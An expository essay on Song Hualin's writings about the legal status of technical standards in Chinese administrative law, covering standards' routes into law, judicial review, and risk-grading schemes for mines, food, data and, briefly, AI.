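# Song Hualin on technical standards in Chinese administrative law and their use in governing AI

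## Technical standards in China and Song Hualin's work on them

A technical standard is a document that sets technical requirements for a product, process or service, such as how pure a medicine must be, what a hospital may discharge into a drain, or what a company should do before it collects a phone number. In China, a committee of specialists usually drafts the standard and a government agency publishes it. No legislature votes on it, but firms must meet some standards before they may sell their products. Song Hualin (宋华琳), a law professor at Nankai University in Tianjin, has written since the 2000s about what technical standards are in Chinese administrative law and how they come to govern conduct without being statutes.

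The legal status of a technical standard can decide whether a contract is valid. In a 2008 case, the High People's Court of Shanxi province declared void an agreement between a skin hospital in Taiyuan and the company it had hired to treat its waste water. The agreement conflicted with GB 18466-2005, a national standard on what medical institutions may discharge. The court held that the standard belonged to the mandatory provisions of "administrative regulations", the name for legislation by the State Council, China's cabinet, but the State Council had never enacted it. Chen Jun and Liu Jingwei (2024), in *还强制性标准以本来面目* ("Restoring mandatory standards to their true face"), consider the ruling plainly mistaken. They say the Supreme People's Court made the same mistake in 2020, when it wrote that a mandatory national standard has the force of an administrative regulation.

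Song studies such documents as a scholar of administrative law, which governs what government agencies may do and how others can hold them to it. His narrower specialty is how the state regulates risk. He was born in 1977 and received his doctorate from Zhejiang University in 2006. A staff profile, Nankai University Law School's *Song Hualin* (2016), lists his research areas as government regulation, health law and network information law. It also lists a prize-winning monograph on drug administration law and 13 expert consultations on making or revising legislation in which he took part. Drugs and food recur throughout his work. They suit the study of technical standards because a statute can require medicines to be safe but cannot sensibly list the permitted impurities of thousands of substances, so someone has to set those limits elsewhere.

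### The kinds of standard

China's Standardization Law, as revised in 2017, provides for national, industry, local, group and enterprise standards, and divides national standards into mandatory and recommended ones. The counts below come from Li, Che and Chen's *Research on the Relationship and Model of Referencing Standards in Laws* (2023) and run to March 2023, except those for local standards, which run to November 2022.

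| Kind | Who issues it | Who must follow it | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national (GB) | The State Council, or an agency it authorises | Everyone concerned | 2,110 |
| Recommended national (GB/T) | The national standardization agency | Nobody, unless a law, an agency or a contract gives it force | 39,889 |
| Industry | A ministry, for its own sector | As above | 99,229 |
| Local | Provincial and some city authorities | As above, within the locality | 83,667 |
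| Group | Associations and other social organisations | Members who agree to it; others if they choose | 53,631 |
| Enterprise | A company | Normally the company itself | No count |

Fewer than 1% of the documents counted are mandatory national standards. Whether anyone has to comply with the others depends on something outside the document.

Recommended standards can also be important. DigiChina's *Chinese Involvement in International Technical Standards* (2021), from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, notes that for several years the fullest treatment of personal data protection in China was in a recommended national standard, the Personal Information Security Specification. China had no dedicated statute on the subject until 2021. The specification came from TC260, the national technical committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, including many on AI safety. Such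 committees bring together officials, companies, research institutes and testing bodies. They draft and review recommended national standards, which the standardization agency then issues under GB/T numbers. For mandatory national standards, the responsible ministry organises the drafting and may entrust it to such a committee.

Mandatory national standards have a narrower scope and a longer procedure. Under the State Administration for Market Regulation's *强制性国家标准管理办法* (2020), which governs them, they may cover health and the safety of life and property, national security, the security of the environment, and the "basic needs" of economic and social management, which is a broad category. A proposal must go through approval, drafting, consultation, technical review and notification to other countries before the standard is numbered and published. The measures also require that an agency be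 clearly responsible for enforcement and that a statute, an administrative regulation or a ministry's rules allow it to act against violators, so the power to punish does not come from the standard itself.

### From the first pharmacopoeia to the 2017 revision

Song's 2009 article 当代中国技术标准法律制度的确立与演进 ("The establishment and evolution of the legal system of technical standards in contemporary China") covers how this arrangement came about. Cheng (2023), in *Thoughts on Mandatory Standards for Health*, cites it on the early food and drug standards. In November 1949, weeks after the founding of the People's Republic, the Ministry of Health called medical experts together to discuss a pharmacopoeia, the official book of drug standards. It was published in 1953. The ministry also issued interim measures on cold refreshments in 1952 and a circular on a uniform standard for a seasoning powder in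 1953.

Standards in that period were instruments of the planned economy. China adopted the Soviet approach in the 1950s. Cheng writes that in 1962 the State Council issued the country's first administrative regulation on standardization, which covered industrial and agricultural products and construction. Government bodies wrote the standards, and enterprises had no right to set their own. All standards were compulsory because they were meant to organise large-scale production. Official texts classed them as technical regulations. *The Administrative Law of Standardization in the PRC*, an older study in English, uses a similar term, "technological laws and regulations".

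The first Standardization Law, passed in 1988, dropped that description but kept mandatory standards at the national, industry and local levels. Two agency documents, issued in 2000 and 2002, then allowed a standard to be mandatory in some clauses and optional in others. As a result, Cheng writes, so many bodies had issued so many overlapping and contradictory mandatory standards that neither users nor inspectors knew which to follow.

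The State Council began clearing out standards in 2015, and the legislature wrote the outcome into the revised standardization law. SESEC's *Standardisation law*, a list kept by a European project on Chinese standardization, dates the revision to 4 November 2017. The revised law took effect on 1 January 2018. It made industry and local standards recommended and gave group standards a legal basis for the first time. It kept the ban on making, selling or importing products that fail a mandatory standard and extended it to services. It also added civil liability and marks on a firm's credit record to the existing administrative and criminal penalties, and required the authorities to publish mandatory standards free of charge and review them every five years.

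Only national standards can be mandatory, unless a statute, an administrative regulation or a State Council decision provides otherwise. In health, the exceptions are the majority. Of the 397 mandatory health standards that Cheng counted in force at the end of 2022, only 59 carried the GB label, while 191 were health-sector standards and 147 were occupational health standards. Cheng doubts that all of these have a firm legal basis, because health statutes seldom authorise the ministry to make mandatory industry standards. The table above is therefore less exact for health, the field Song knows best.

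The revision moved the system only part of the way toward the market, through group standards and the arrangement by which companies publicly declare which standards they apply. SESEC's *Recent Chinas Standardization Development* (2026) still describes a "strongly government-controlled system", and advises foreign companies to get involved early because standards increasingly affect access to the Chinese market.

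### The ranks of legislation

Chinese legislation is ranked, and a lower rank may not contradict a higher one. The constitution ranks highest, and statutes passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee come next. They are followed by the State Council's administrative regulations and then the departmental rules of individual ministries. Provinces and larger cities have their own regulations and rules. Li and colleagues counted 306 statutes, 599 administrative regulations and 12,756 departmental rules in March 2023.

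Administrative normative documents sit below all this and are far more numerous. They are the notices, opinions and circulars that agencies issue without going through the procedure for legislation. He Haibo (2021), in *论法院对规范性文件的附带审查* ("On courts' incidental review of normative documents"), compares normative documents of all kinds to an ocean and formal legislation to islands scattered in it. Limits on buying homes and the minimum living allowance for city residents both began in administrative documents of this kind. He Haibo argues that such documents work almost like law in practice, and that some officials know the documents without knowing the law. Nobody can sue over such a document by itself, but since a 2014 change to the Administrative Litigation Law, a court may examine one when hearing a case about a decision that relied on it.

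A text's legal rank affects how a judge may use it. Wang Jun sets out the Supreme People's Court's rules on what a judgment may cite in *民事裁判援引规章及行政规范性文件的审查义务*, an article on civil judges' duty to review rules and normative documents. In an administrative case, the judge may cite a departmental rule directly, but may use a normative document only in the reasoning, and only after finding it lawful and valid. In civil cases, the same limits apply to departmental rules.

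Standards do not fit easily into this hierarchy. A mandatory national standard binds people across the whole country and usually comes from an agency, which makes it look like a departmental rule. But the agency makes it under the Standardization Law, and the Legislation Law does not list standards among the forms of legislation. A recommended standard, formally optional but often influential in practice, is closer to a normative document. According to Li and colleagues, standards also differ from legislation in content, because legislation gives people rights and duties, while a standard describes how to do something or what result to reach. Scholars disagree on how to classify standards. Sun (2024), in *The Legal Logic and Realization of Technical Standards*, classes them as a technical type of legal norm, while Chen Wei (2022), in *作为规范的技术标准及其与法律的关系* ("Technical standards as norms and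 their relation to law"), denies that they are norms of public law.

Li and colleagues point out that standards outside China are voluntary, and the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade has a separate term, "technical regulation", for binding requirements. According to Wu and Liu (2026), in *Technical Regulations under WTO/TBT Agreement*, China's mandatory standards correspond mainly to technical regulations, and China notifies them to the WTO as such. Liu and Chen Jun had earlier blamed this practice on the habit of mistaking standards for law. China's own definition of a technical regulation is in a recommended standard, GB/T 20000.1-2014. Chen and Liu (2024), in *Interpretation of Technical Regulations from the Perspective of Standardization*, read that definition broadly, to cover everything from statutes down to those normative documents that in fact serve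 as sources of law.

### Song's writings

The 2009 article, which appeared in the journal 学习与探索 (*Study and Exploration*) three years after Song's doctorate, examines the history of how a legal regime for standards arose and changed in China. According to Nankai University Law School, his later research on China's food safety standards and their legal system won first prize at a national forum on food safety law in 2011.

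His recent work is about the regulation of risk more generally. In 2024, in 风险规制的法律规范构造 ("The construction of legal norms for risk regulation"), he examined how legal provisions on risk are put together, with drug safety as the example. That year he and Tang Man also asked, in 论行政许可的合理设定, when the law should require a licence. Song and Zhao Jingyao (2024), in 美国行政法中政策声明制定程序及启示, study policy statements, which are agency documents that have no legal force in American law but may bind in fact. They compare these with the many guidance documents in Chinese administration and ask what procedure agencies should follow in drafting them. The article is about guidance documents, but recommended standards raise a very similar difficulty.

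人工智能立法中的规制结构设计 ("Designing the regulatory structure in AI legislation"), also from 2024, discusses how a law on AI should organise its regulation. Song's 论风险分级分类规制的法治化 (2025), whose English abstract is titled "Bringing Risk Classification and Categorization-Based Regulation under the Rule of Law", discusses what justifies the state in treating risky activities more strictly than safer ones, who should draw the line between them and by what procedure, and which controls belong on each side. Most of the examples are again physical (food, medicines, infectious diseases and mines), but the article also covers data. The Data Security Law calls for a system of classifying and grading data, and Song points to a recommended national standard, GB/T 43697-2024, for the factors that determine the grade, which include the data's scale, precision and importance. Song has studied this kind of role for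 technical standards since the 2000s.

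## How a technical standard acquires legal effect

Before his 2009 history, Song wrote three articles on the legal status of standards. 论行政规则对司法的规范效应 ("The normative effect of administrative rules on the judiciary", 2006) uses standards to study how agency documents influence courts. 论技术标准的法律性质 ("The legal nature of technical standards", 2008) examines where standards fit among the norms of administrative law, and 制度能力与司法节制 ("Institutional capacity and judicial restraint", 2008) discusses how closely judges should review standards.

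### Law in substance, if not in form

According to Sun, Song's 2008 article on the legal nature of standards examines their form and substance separately and concludes from both that standards are a kind of legal norm. Chen Wei cites the same article as arguing that standards are not law if judged by the procedure for making them, but are legal norms in substance if judged by their role in regulation, because a standard that a law cites performs a legal function. The two summaries are compatible. On this reading, a mandatory standard lacks the form of legislation but regulates conduct much as legislation does.

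Neither summary gives a formal reason other than procedure. The issuing body must matter too, and Song's 2009 article helps to explain why. In a passage that Chen Wei quotes, Song writes that non-governmental organisations wrote the first technical standards in Western countries, and that market competition rather than state coercion made them effective. In China the state wrote the standards from the start, which makes it harder to treat them as private advice.

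The 2006 title classes standards as "administrative rules" (行政规则), the term administrative lawyers use for rules that an agency makes to direct its own officials and that in principle do not bind outsiders. Song's subject was the effect of such rules on the courts, so he seems to have meant rules that also have an effect outside the agency. Sun places the 2006 article among those that distinguish standards from law, and the 2008 article among those that equate them. Song may have changed his mind, but more likely he was addressing different questions in the two articles, since a document can influence judges whether or not it counts as law.

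### Four routes into law

The simplest way for a technical standard to acquire legal effect is for a statute to require compliance with it. The Standardization Law requires compliance with mandatory standards, and the Food Safety Law requires compliance with food safety standards. The statute contains both the duty and the penalty. Chen Jun and Liu point out that GB/T 1.1-2020, the national standard for writing standards, requires drafters to leave out legal liability and penalties. Song's 2025 article mentions a related case, in which the Administrative Licensing Law allows the state to require a licence for equipment and products that officials must test against technical standards. A product that fails the test gets no licence.

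A law or rule can also cite a standard, whether mandatory or recommended. Chen Jun and Liu give the example of a 2007 departmental rule on the security of information systems, which named one mandatory standard and a series of recommended ones, most of them by number, and required operators to build their security facilities accordingly. The recommended standards became compulsory for those operators but stayed voluntary for everyone else. Li Jia and Cui Yujie (2026), in *Theories Interpretation, Operational Mechanisms, and Institutional Prospects of Standards Cited in Regulations*, divide citation into direct and indirect. A law may give a standard's number, as the 2007 rule did, or refer to a whole class, as the Product Quality Law does with national and industry standards on safety. A reference to a class includes standards that do not exist yet. This keeps the law up to date, but it also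 lets a standards committee change what the law requires without the legislature doing anything.

Song's recent work is mostly about a third route, in which an agency uses a standard to make an open legal concept specific. For example, the Biosafety Law grades biotechnology research by its "degree of risk" to public health, industry, agriculture and the environment, and somebody has to decide what degree counts as high. Song argues that the legislature should fix the framework, because a high grade brings restrictions on basic rights, but should leave the detail to agencies, which have the specialists and can revise their documents. Knowledge in these fields is provisional, and a limit written into a statute may be wrong by the time anyone applies it.

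Song adds that an agency doing this goes beyond interpreting the statute, because it makes the statute's content concrete and "creatively" fills out provisions that state only a principle. Some of the rule that people must live by therefore comes from the standard and could not be worked out from the statutory text, even in theory. He also observes that firms use the detailed criteria to predict their own grade and adjust their conduct accordingly, which gives the criteria de facto binding effect.

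Finally, standards can acquire legal effect through the courts. According to Sun, Song's 2006 article dealt with how standards affect fact-finding in administrative trials, decisions about breach of contract, and the line between criminal and innocent conduct. Sun's own examples show how much can depend on the choice of standard. In Nantong, the environmental authority had penalised a shipyard based on a noise report. When residents' claim for damages reached the appeal court, the judges gave the report no weight because the testers had applied residential limits to an industrial area and had not measured in the prescribed way, so nobody had to question the standard itself.

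A court can also act when there is a gap in the standards. Chen Wei cites a guiding case of the Supreme People's Court in which the judges held that a substance could be a pollutant even though no environmental standard listed it, because it could cause harm.

Song therefore describes the third route at length in his own words and touches on the first. The evidence for how he treats citation and the courts comes from what Chen Wei and Sun report.

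### From Article 21 to a decision about a dataset

The data example in Song's 2025 article illustrates the third route. Article 21 of the Data Security Law requires data to be graded by how much harm would follow if something happened to them, which is the kind of open concept Song means. It also requires the relevant departments to draw up catalogues of "important data". The recommended standard GB/T 43697-2024 supplies the detail. The factors Song quotes from it include the data's precision, scale, importance, depth and coverage, and the field, group and region they concern.

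*Feasible Connection between National Standards and Novel Laws* (Tang Hongyu and Wu Mengting, 2026) describes the procedure for sorting and grading data. The user first sorts the data by industry and then by some feature of the business, such as the department responsible or what the data describe. The user then grades the data by who or what would be harmed, and how badly, if someone leaked, altered or destroyed them, or illegally obtained, used or shared them.

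| Who or what would suffer | Especially serious harm | Serious harm | Ordinary harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Core data | Core data | Important data |
| The economy, social order or the public interest | Core data | Important data | General data |
| The rights of an organisation or individual | General data | General data | General data |

Suppose a ride-hailing company holds two years of trip records for one city. It classes them as transport data and, in assessing the factors, finds that they are precise to a few metres and cover the whole city, including the streets around a military site. If a leak would harm only the passengers, the table grades the records as general data, however serious that harm. If a leak would also do ordinary harm to national security, by showing who visits the site and when, they are important data. If the harm to national security would be serious,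 they are core data. A dataset that mixes grades takes the highest one, and the company must reassess the grade when the data or their use changes.

The departments, rather than the company, decide what goes into the catalogues under Article 21 of the Data Security Law. An official who finds the trip records there will treat them as important data, which the law protects more strongly. If the company neglects that protection, any penalty has to rest on the law, because a recommended standard is not legally binding. Yet the standard has probably had the most influence on how the records are classified, because it turned "harm to national security" into a question about metres and street coverage, and both the company and the official will have used it to answer that question.

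This example fits Song's argument less well than his others do. Under the Biosafety Law, the ministries named in the statute write the detailed criteria. Article 21 of the Data Security Law, by contrast, leaves the catalogues to the departments and does not cite GB/T 43697-2024, which the national standardization agency issued. So the agency that made the concept specific is not the body the statute assigned to do it. An official who disagrees with the standard's table is free to depart from it, at least formally.

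### Is a mandatory standard law?

Chen Jun and Liu hold without qualification that a standard gives nobody rights or duties, a view they share with Li and colleagues. They describe the obligation to follow a standard as an "external constraint" that comes from a statute. They read even the general command in the Standardization Law as another case of a law citing standards. They object to judgments such as one from 2016, in which a Shenyang court listed a clause of the noise standard GB 22337-2008 beside articles of the Contract Law as the legal basis for its decision.

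Chen Jun and Liu disagree with Song mostly about wording. Song holds that a standard cited by a law performs a legal function, while they would attribute that function to the law itself. On either view, a manufacturer may not sell a product that fails the standard, and the agency punishes violations under the same statute. Sun's view is even closer to theirs, despite the label "technical legal norm", because Sun also derives the substantive force of standards from their citation in law. Sun adds the formal reason that standards, much like normative documents, are made on a statutory basis and by a fixed procedure.

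Chen Jun and Liu seem to be right about the source of a mandatory standard's force, and Song can accept the point without giving up much. Their account is less helpful with GB/T 43697-2024. Article 21 does not invoke it, so on their view it has no compulsory force. That is correct, but it doesn't explain why a company would be unwise to ignore the standard. Song's focus on how a document functions in regulation is better suited to such cases.

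Chen Wei's position in this disagreement can affect who wins a case. He compares a standard in a statute to the word "firearm" in a criminal provision. Only the provision has legal force; the firearm is a fact that the law has to recognise. Standards help with this recognition by letting a court decide at reasonable cost whether, for example, a car is of acceptable quality, a question on which each person would otherwise have a private opinion. But if a standard is only a tool for recognising facts, a judge who finds a better tool may use it, provided it serves the same purpose as the law in question and the judge gives strong reasons.

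He applies this to a dispute in Yantai between two farmers. One complained that the other's greenhouse was taller than a provincial standard allowed and blocked light from his crops. The court rejected the claim because the standard was recommended, not mandatory. Chen Wei thinks the judges could have found for the plaintiff, since compliance with mandatory standards is a minimum and a recommended standard may be the more sensible measure of whether a building blocks a neighbour's light. A judge who treats standards as legal norms, with the mandatory ones binding and the rest optional, will tend to decide as the Yantai court did.

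The same reasoning applies to a manufacturer who is sued over a product that met the national standard. Chen Wei would accept compliance as a defence only while the standard still describes a safe product. If the standard were itself law, a judge would find it much harder to say that it was out of date.

Tang and Wu take a middle position, which they call limited citation. A law may cite a standard's definitions, methods and conclusions, and the standard then has legal effect only within the scope of the citation. For example, a law could cite GB/T 43697-2024 for its definition of "important data" and its grading procedure, but not for its definition of "personal information", because a statute already defines that term. They also want a legality check before any citation and would not let a court decide a case on a cited standard alone. These safeguards would change outcomes, because the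 Shenyang judgment and others like it would need a firmer basis in legislation.

Tang and Wu also write that even a mandatory standard has no legal force until a law or regulation cites it. If the general command in the Standardization Law counts as a citation, as Chen Jun and Liu believe, every mandatory standard already meets this condition. If a more specific citation is necessary, a mandatory standard that no other law mentions has no legal force. Such cases should be rare, since the 2020 measures require a legal basis for enforcement.

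### Restraint and its cost

Someone may want to challenge a standard in court, whatever its legal status. Song's second article of 2008 argues for judicial restraint, and its title links this to institutional capacity, meaning what courts are equipped to do. Sun cites it for the observation that judges normally consider only the clauses an agency relied on, and only whether those clauses should apply.

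A case for judicial restraint can be drawn from Song's later work. In 2025 he argues for leaving detailed criteria to agencies rather than the legislature because agencies have expert staff and information, and because science changes quickly. These reasons apply at least as well to judges. Setting a limit on a contaminant also requires deciding how much risk is acceptable, which evidence alone cannot settle. Chen Wei is more willing than most to let judges set aside a standard in a particular case, but agrees that they should not rewrite it. Judges are not scientists, they work to deadlines, and they have no mandate to make the value judgments that go into a standard.

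The objection to judicial restraint is that perhaps nobody outside the agency will then check the standard. He Haibo, writing about normative documents in general, thinks that courts can be both active and modest. In his view, a judge should examine the document behind a decision even if the plaintiff hasn't asked for this or the decision doesn't mention the document. The judge should be strict about whether the agency had the power to issue the document, but fault its procedure only for serious illegality and its content only if it is manifestly improper. Under that test, a standard could survive most disputes about its exact figures but still fail if its drafters had ignored something obvious. Song's 2025 article contains a similar idea, which a court could apply without redoing the science. He writes that agencies must consider the relevant factors when they grade risks, and that they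 weigh these factors improperly if they give one clearly too much or too little weight.

In practice courts do much less. Yu Yang (2024), in *规范性文件附带审查制度的实效困境及化解路径* ("The practical difficulties of incidental review of normative documents and how to resolve them"), collected 1,155 judgments from May 2015 to January 2022 that mentioned the provision on such review. The judges ignored the request in 8% and refused it in 69.5%. They reviewed the document in 260 cases, or 22.5%, and found it unlawful in 26. The problem is older than the 2014 reform. Yu Jun and Zhang Wen (2016), in *行政规范性文件司法审查权的实效性考察* ("An examination of the effectiveness of judicial review of administrative normative documents"), found the power largely ineffective in 14 cases from the Supreme People's Court's gazette.

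Some of the refusals were justified, for example where the main lawsuit was inadmissible. But Yu Yang also describes incentives to refuse that have little to do with the merits. Review takes time and earns a judge no credit for an extra case, and a document the court finds unlawful stays in force for everyone outside the case. Yu Yang cites a survey of 40 judges in Shanghai, 24 of whom admitted they were reluctant to review documents from agencies that ranked above their court.

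These problems are probably worse for technical standards, although Yu Yang's figures do not separate them out. National standards come from the top of the administration. Judges often approve a document because it does not conflict with higher law, even when higher law does not address the subject, and statutes rarely contain figures that a technical limit could contradict. Some judges also refuse to review a document that the agency's written decision did not cite. If an official used GB/T 43697-2024 to grade the trip records but cited only Article 21, those judges would not review the standard.

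It is unsettled whether this kind of review covers standards. The Administrative Litigation Law allows it for normative documents issued by State Council departments and by local governments and their departments, which leaves out any standard the State Council issues in its own name. Chen Jun and Liu list several official rules that exclude standards from the definition of normative documents, including those of the Ministry of Agriculture, Shanghai and the national standardization agency. A judge could cite these rules to refuse review, but they govern how agencies manage their paperwork and need not bind a court interpreting a different statute. Yu Yang argues that judges should go by a document's effect on outsiders rather than its form, and Sun assumes that parties can request review of a standard when an agency has used it as a legal basis.

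Chen Wei's theory avoids the difficulty. If a standard is a means of establishing facts, a judge needs no special power to test it as part of the evidence. This is the more promising course for the ride-hailing company. Without challenging GB/T 43697-2024, it could argue that a leak of its records would not cause the harm that Article 21 describes, or that the official misapplied the table, as the noise testers in Nantong misapplied theirs. A court that accepted either argument would decide only that company's case and leave the standard unchanged for later cases.

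## Grading risks and deciding who writes the criteria

It is easier to influence criteria while an agency is writing them than to challenge them in court afterwards. Song's article on risk grading, in the September 2025 issue of *Global Law Review*, is largely about the drafting stage. In December 2024 the State Council's General Office had told ministries to set up graded inspection systems in their own fields by June 2025, so each ministry had to decide which firms counted as risky.

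### Why the state should grade risks

Song treats risk as the harm an event would cause multiplied by its probability over a given period. In his view, regulating large and small risks identically would treat unlike things alike and so breach the principle of equal treatment. He then gives two fuller justifications for grading risks.

The principle of proportionality limits how far the state may restrict people's freedom for a public purpose. It has three tests. The suitability test requires a measure to help achieve its purpose. The necessity test requires an agency to choose the least restrictive of several equally effective measures. The balance test rules out even that measure if it does more harm than the public purpose is worth. For example, requiring a licence for every market stall might make food safer, but it would fail the necessity test if registration and occasional inspections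 worked just as well.

The other justification is that the state has too few inspectors and too little money to control every risk. Song wants agencies to concentrate on the larger risks and leave some smaller ones to firms. He observes that this seemingly dull technical exercise involves deciding which dangers the public will have to tolerate. Fixed grades also restrain agencies after an accident, when policymakers tend to prefer the strictest response whatever it costs.

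Song presents the two justifications as complementary, and usually they are, since a small risk deserves both light restrictions and little of an inspector's time. They can conflict when a serious risk is expensive to inspect. An agency short of money might leave that risk alone, even though proportionality would justify strict control.

### What goes into the statute

Song argues that the division of labour between the legislature and the agencies should depend on how heavily a grade restricts people's rights. The heavier the restriction, the more precise the statute has to be. For example, the Biosafety Law requires people, vehicles and goods assessed as high-risk to enter China through designated border crossings, and a restriction of that kind needs a basis in the statute.

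Legislation can also name the agency that will write the criteria and list what it must consider. The State Council's regulation on cosmetics, for example, gives the task to the national drug regulator and requires it to consider a product's claimed effects, the part of the body it is for, its form and its users.

The criteria may be general or may be a list of specific items. The State Council's regulation on chemicals used to make illegal drugs lists 12 substances in the first class, five in the second and six in the third. With a list, firms know exactly which rules apply to them and local officials have little discretion, but the list is slow to change. A general criterion such as "degree of risk" can cover a new technology at once, but its meaning is more open to dispute. Most schemes have three grades. Song suggests that this is because risk is too uncertain for finer divisions to be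 accurate, and because an agency needs a distinct set of measures for each grade. Exceptions include genetically modified organisms in agriculture, which have four grades, and radioactive sources, which have five.

### Points and weights

Food businesses in China receive a grade from A, the lowest risk, to D, the highest. The Food Safety Law bases the grading on risk monitoring, risk assessments and the general state of food safety, from which an inspector can learn very little about a particular bakery. Measures issued in 2016 turn these considerations into factors scored with points. Song uses the food measures to distinguish static risk factors from dynamic ones. Static factors, such as the type of food, the size of the business and who eats the product, change little and mostly affect how much harm an accident would do. Dynamic factors, such as how well the firm controls production, whether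 its staff are qualified and whether it has broken the law, affect how likely an accident is.

A maker of infant formula cannot change the fact that babies drink its product, but it can improve its grade by controlling production better. A careless biscuit factory can likewise lose a good grade. A scheme with only static factors would be easier to run, but it would give neither firm a reason to take more care.

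Song illustrates weighting with the National Mine Safety Administration's scheme for non-coal mines. For underground mines, inherent risk and safety equipment carry 30 points each, safety management 25 and staff quality 15, for a total of 100. "Positive incentives" carry another 12. Each heading has sub-items worth between 0 and 4 points, with conditions for each score.

A simplified calculation, in which more points mean more danger and the incentives are left out, shows how much the totals depend on the weights. One hypothetical mine is on a dangerous site but is well run, so it gets 80% of the possible points for inherent risk and 20% of those under the other three headings. A second has a safer site but a careless operator, so it gets 20% for inherent risk and 50% under the other headings. The table compares their totals under the actual weights with their totals if inherent risk carried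 50 points and the other headings shared the remaining 50.

| Mine | Inherent risk 30, other headings 70 | Inherent risk 50, other headings 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous site, well run | 24 + 14 = 38 | 40 + 10 = 50 |
| Safer site, badly run | 6 + 35 = 41 | 10 + 25 = 35 |

Changing only the weights reverses the ranking of the two mines. The badly run mine is the riskier one under the actual weights and clearly the safer one under the alternative. An agency that mainly wants to watch dangerous sites will prefer the alternative weights, while one that wants to put pressure on careless operators will prefer the actual ones. Better geological data would not settle this choice, which is why Song says that weights reflect the preferences of the people who design a scheme. He adds that an agency can give internal management more weight to make firms improve their own controls, which he calls "regulated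 self-regulation". The 12 points for incentives probably serve a similar purpose.

Some schemes multiply factors instead of adding points. Song mentions a formula that calculates a risk score by multiplying the likelihood of an accident, how often people are exposed to the danger and how badly it would injure them. Adding points means good management can compensate for a dangerous site, whereas with multiplication an accident that would kill many people keeps the score high unless it is very unlikely or hardly anyone is exposed.

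### Who takes part in writing the criteria

A points table leaves the official who visits a mine with less to decide, because its designers have already made many of the important choices. Song concludes that consultation has to happen at the design stage. Experts can estimate how often a tunnel will collapse, but people with different values will still disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

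Song also argues that agencies are legally required to follow the procedures for major administrative decisions, including public participation and expert review, when they grade risks. The State Council's interim regulations on such decisions cover major public policies on market regulation, social management and environmental protection, along with other matters that greatly affect the economy or the public's vital interests, and he says risk grading falls into both categories. His argument is convincing for a new national scheme that decides which firms need a licence, but less so for a change to one sub-item in a points table. He does not say how small a change has to be before the agency may skip the procedures.

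Some legislation already requires consultation. Before the drug regulator changes the classification of medical devices, it must hear from the companies that register, make and sell them, the institutions that use them, and industry associations. It does not have to consult patients. Song cites the provision with approval, but he argues for broader consultation that includes the public as well as industry and experts.

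In a 2007 article, Song had already discussed who participates in writing technical standards. Wide participation is an accepted principle in standardization. *标准化基础* ("Basis of Standardization"), a textbook from Tsinghua University Press, lists companies, government, associations, consumers, and testing and certification bodies as the usual participants, and warns that their aims often differ and may conflict. An agency that puts its grading criteria into a technical standard could therefore get some of the consultation Song wants from the ordinary drafting procedure, though consumers may have little influence on a committee full of engineers and company representatives.

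The American policy statements that Song studied with Zhao Jingyao raise the question of how much procedure a document without legal force needs. US agencies may issue them without the public notice and comment that federal law requires for binding rules. According to Song and Zhao, procedural controls on these statements first grew, then met a reaction against excessive formality, and more recently shifted toward online and flexible procedures. The process may now include drafting, review, public comment, publication and later evaluation, depending on the type of statement. Courts have some control over the process, for example when an agency rejects a petition from the public.

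Song and Zhao recommend that China make its procedure for guidance documents more regular but keep it flexible, and assess each document before and after issuing it. The advice also suits grading criteria. Song prefers agencies to the legislature for their speed, and a full consultation on every revision would remove much of that speed. But if firms follow a document in practice, its lack of legal force is a poor reason not to consult them.

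### Matching the measures to the grade

Song's clearest example of measures that become stricter with each grade is the Animal Disease Prevention Law. For diseases in the third and mildest class, the authorities organise prevention and treatment. For the second class, they may also isolate or cull animals and restrict movement in and out of the area, as needed. For the first class, they seal off the infected area. Even then, Song wants officials to avoid indiscriminate closures if they can trace the source of the disease and how it spreads.

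For high-risk activities in general, Song thinks agencies should make more use of stricter tools, including licences, bans and standard-setting. The law requires a licence to run diving or high-altitude tours, for example, and bans shops from selling the most tightly controlled class of psychotropic drugs. In his scheme, a technical standard can both help an agency decide how risky something is, as GB/T 43697-2024 does for data, and set the requirements that a high-risk product has to meet.

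For low risks, Song prefers filing, disclosure and self-regulation. Makers of the lowest-risk medical devices only have to file information about the devices, which the agency keeps for later checks. Disclosure leaves even more to the market, because customers decide what to do with the information. Firms that regulate themselves still need qualified managers, a system for controlling risks and corresponding records. Mines graded A or B mostly manage themselves, subject to random checks, so the weights used in grading can determine whether inspectors visit a mine regularly.

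Song would also match inspections to risk. He describes a Dutch system for food businesses in which officials inspect a fully compliant "green" firm every two years and an "amber" firm, with one or more violations, every year. A "red" firm, with three or more violations, faces strict supervision or closure. For low-risk matters in China, he thinks officials should generally inspect only if a superior orders it, the law requires it or there is evidence of a violation.

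### Problems that Song concedes

Song sees limits to grading. A scheme can include only so many indicators, and many things that make a business dangerous do not fit into a category, so grading can become a new form of the uniform treatment it was supposed to replace. Firms may also work on whatever earns points and neglect other risks. He proposes designing better indicators, drawing on scientific consensus and practical research. That should help, but firms can learn to satisfy better indicators too. His reminder that a grade mainly sets the agency's priorities is more useful. An official dealing with a particular violation must still establish the facts and apply the law, whatever the firm's grade.

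Song also worries that firms with a low-risk grade will escape attention and become careless, and that many small risks may build up into a large one. He therefore wants agencies to keep some contact with these firms through guidance, reporting, infrequent inspections and third-party checks. But this takes staff whom the agencies had hoped to use elsewhere.

Finally, grading by formula conflicts with cooperative regulation, in which agencies, firms and other interested parties negotiate what each should do. If a formula sets the grade and the grade determines the measures, they have little left to negotiate. Song recommends combining public-law and private-law tools, but he does not explain how a firm could bargain over a grade without weakening the system for everyone else. Consultation on the criteria may be the best available answer, since it lets the parties negotiate before any grades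 are set.

### From mines to AI

In 2025, Song cites his 2024 article on the regulatory structure of AI legislation when he discusses the European Union's AI Act. The act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including biometric identification, decisions on public benefits, credit scoring and uses in the courts. Song says this is because of the rights at stake, such as dignity, privacy, equality and access to an effective remedy. A credit-scoring system doesn't physically injure anyone, so a scheme that counted only accidents would grade it as low-risk. He uses the European categories as evidence that grading has to include value judgments.

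Other Chinese scholars have doubts about the European model. Ding Xiaodong, in *人工智能风险的法律规制* ("The legal regulation of AI risk", 2024), considers its grades unscientific and rigid, and blames the attempt to regulate all AI risks uniformly. Ding would regulate AI by context, focusing on those who use it or the products that contain it. Song can answer the charge that the grades are unscientific, because he never thought science alone could produce them. The charge of rigidity is harder for him to dismiss, since it is close to his own worry about indicators. A general-purpose language model can write a poem or help to assess a loan application, and one grade for the model would suit only one of these uses.

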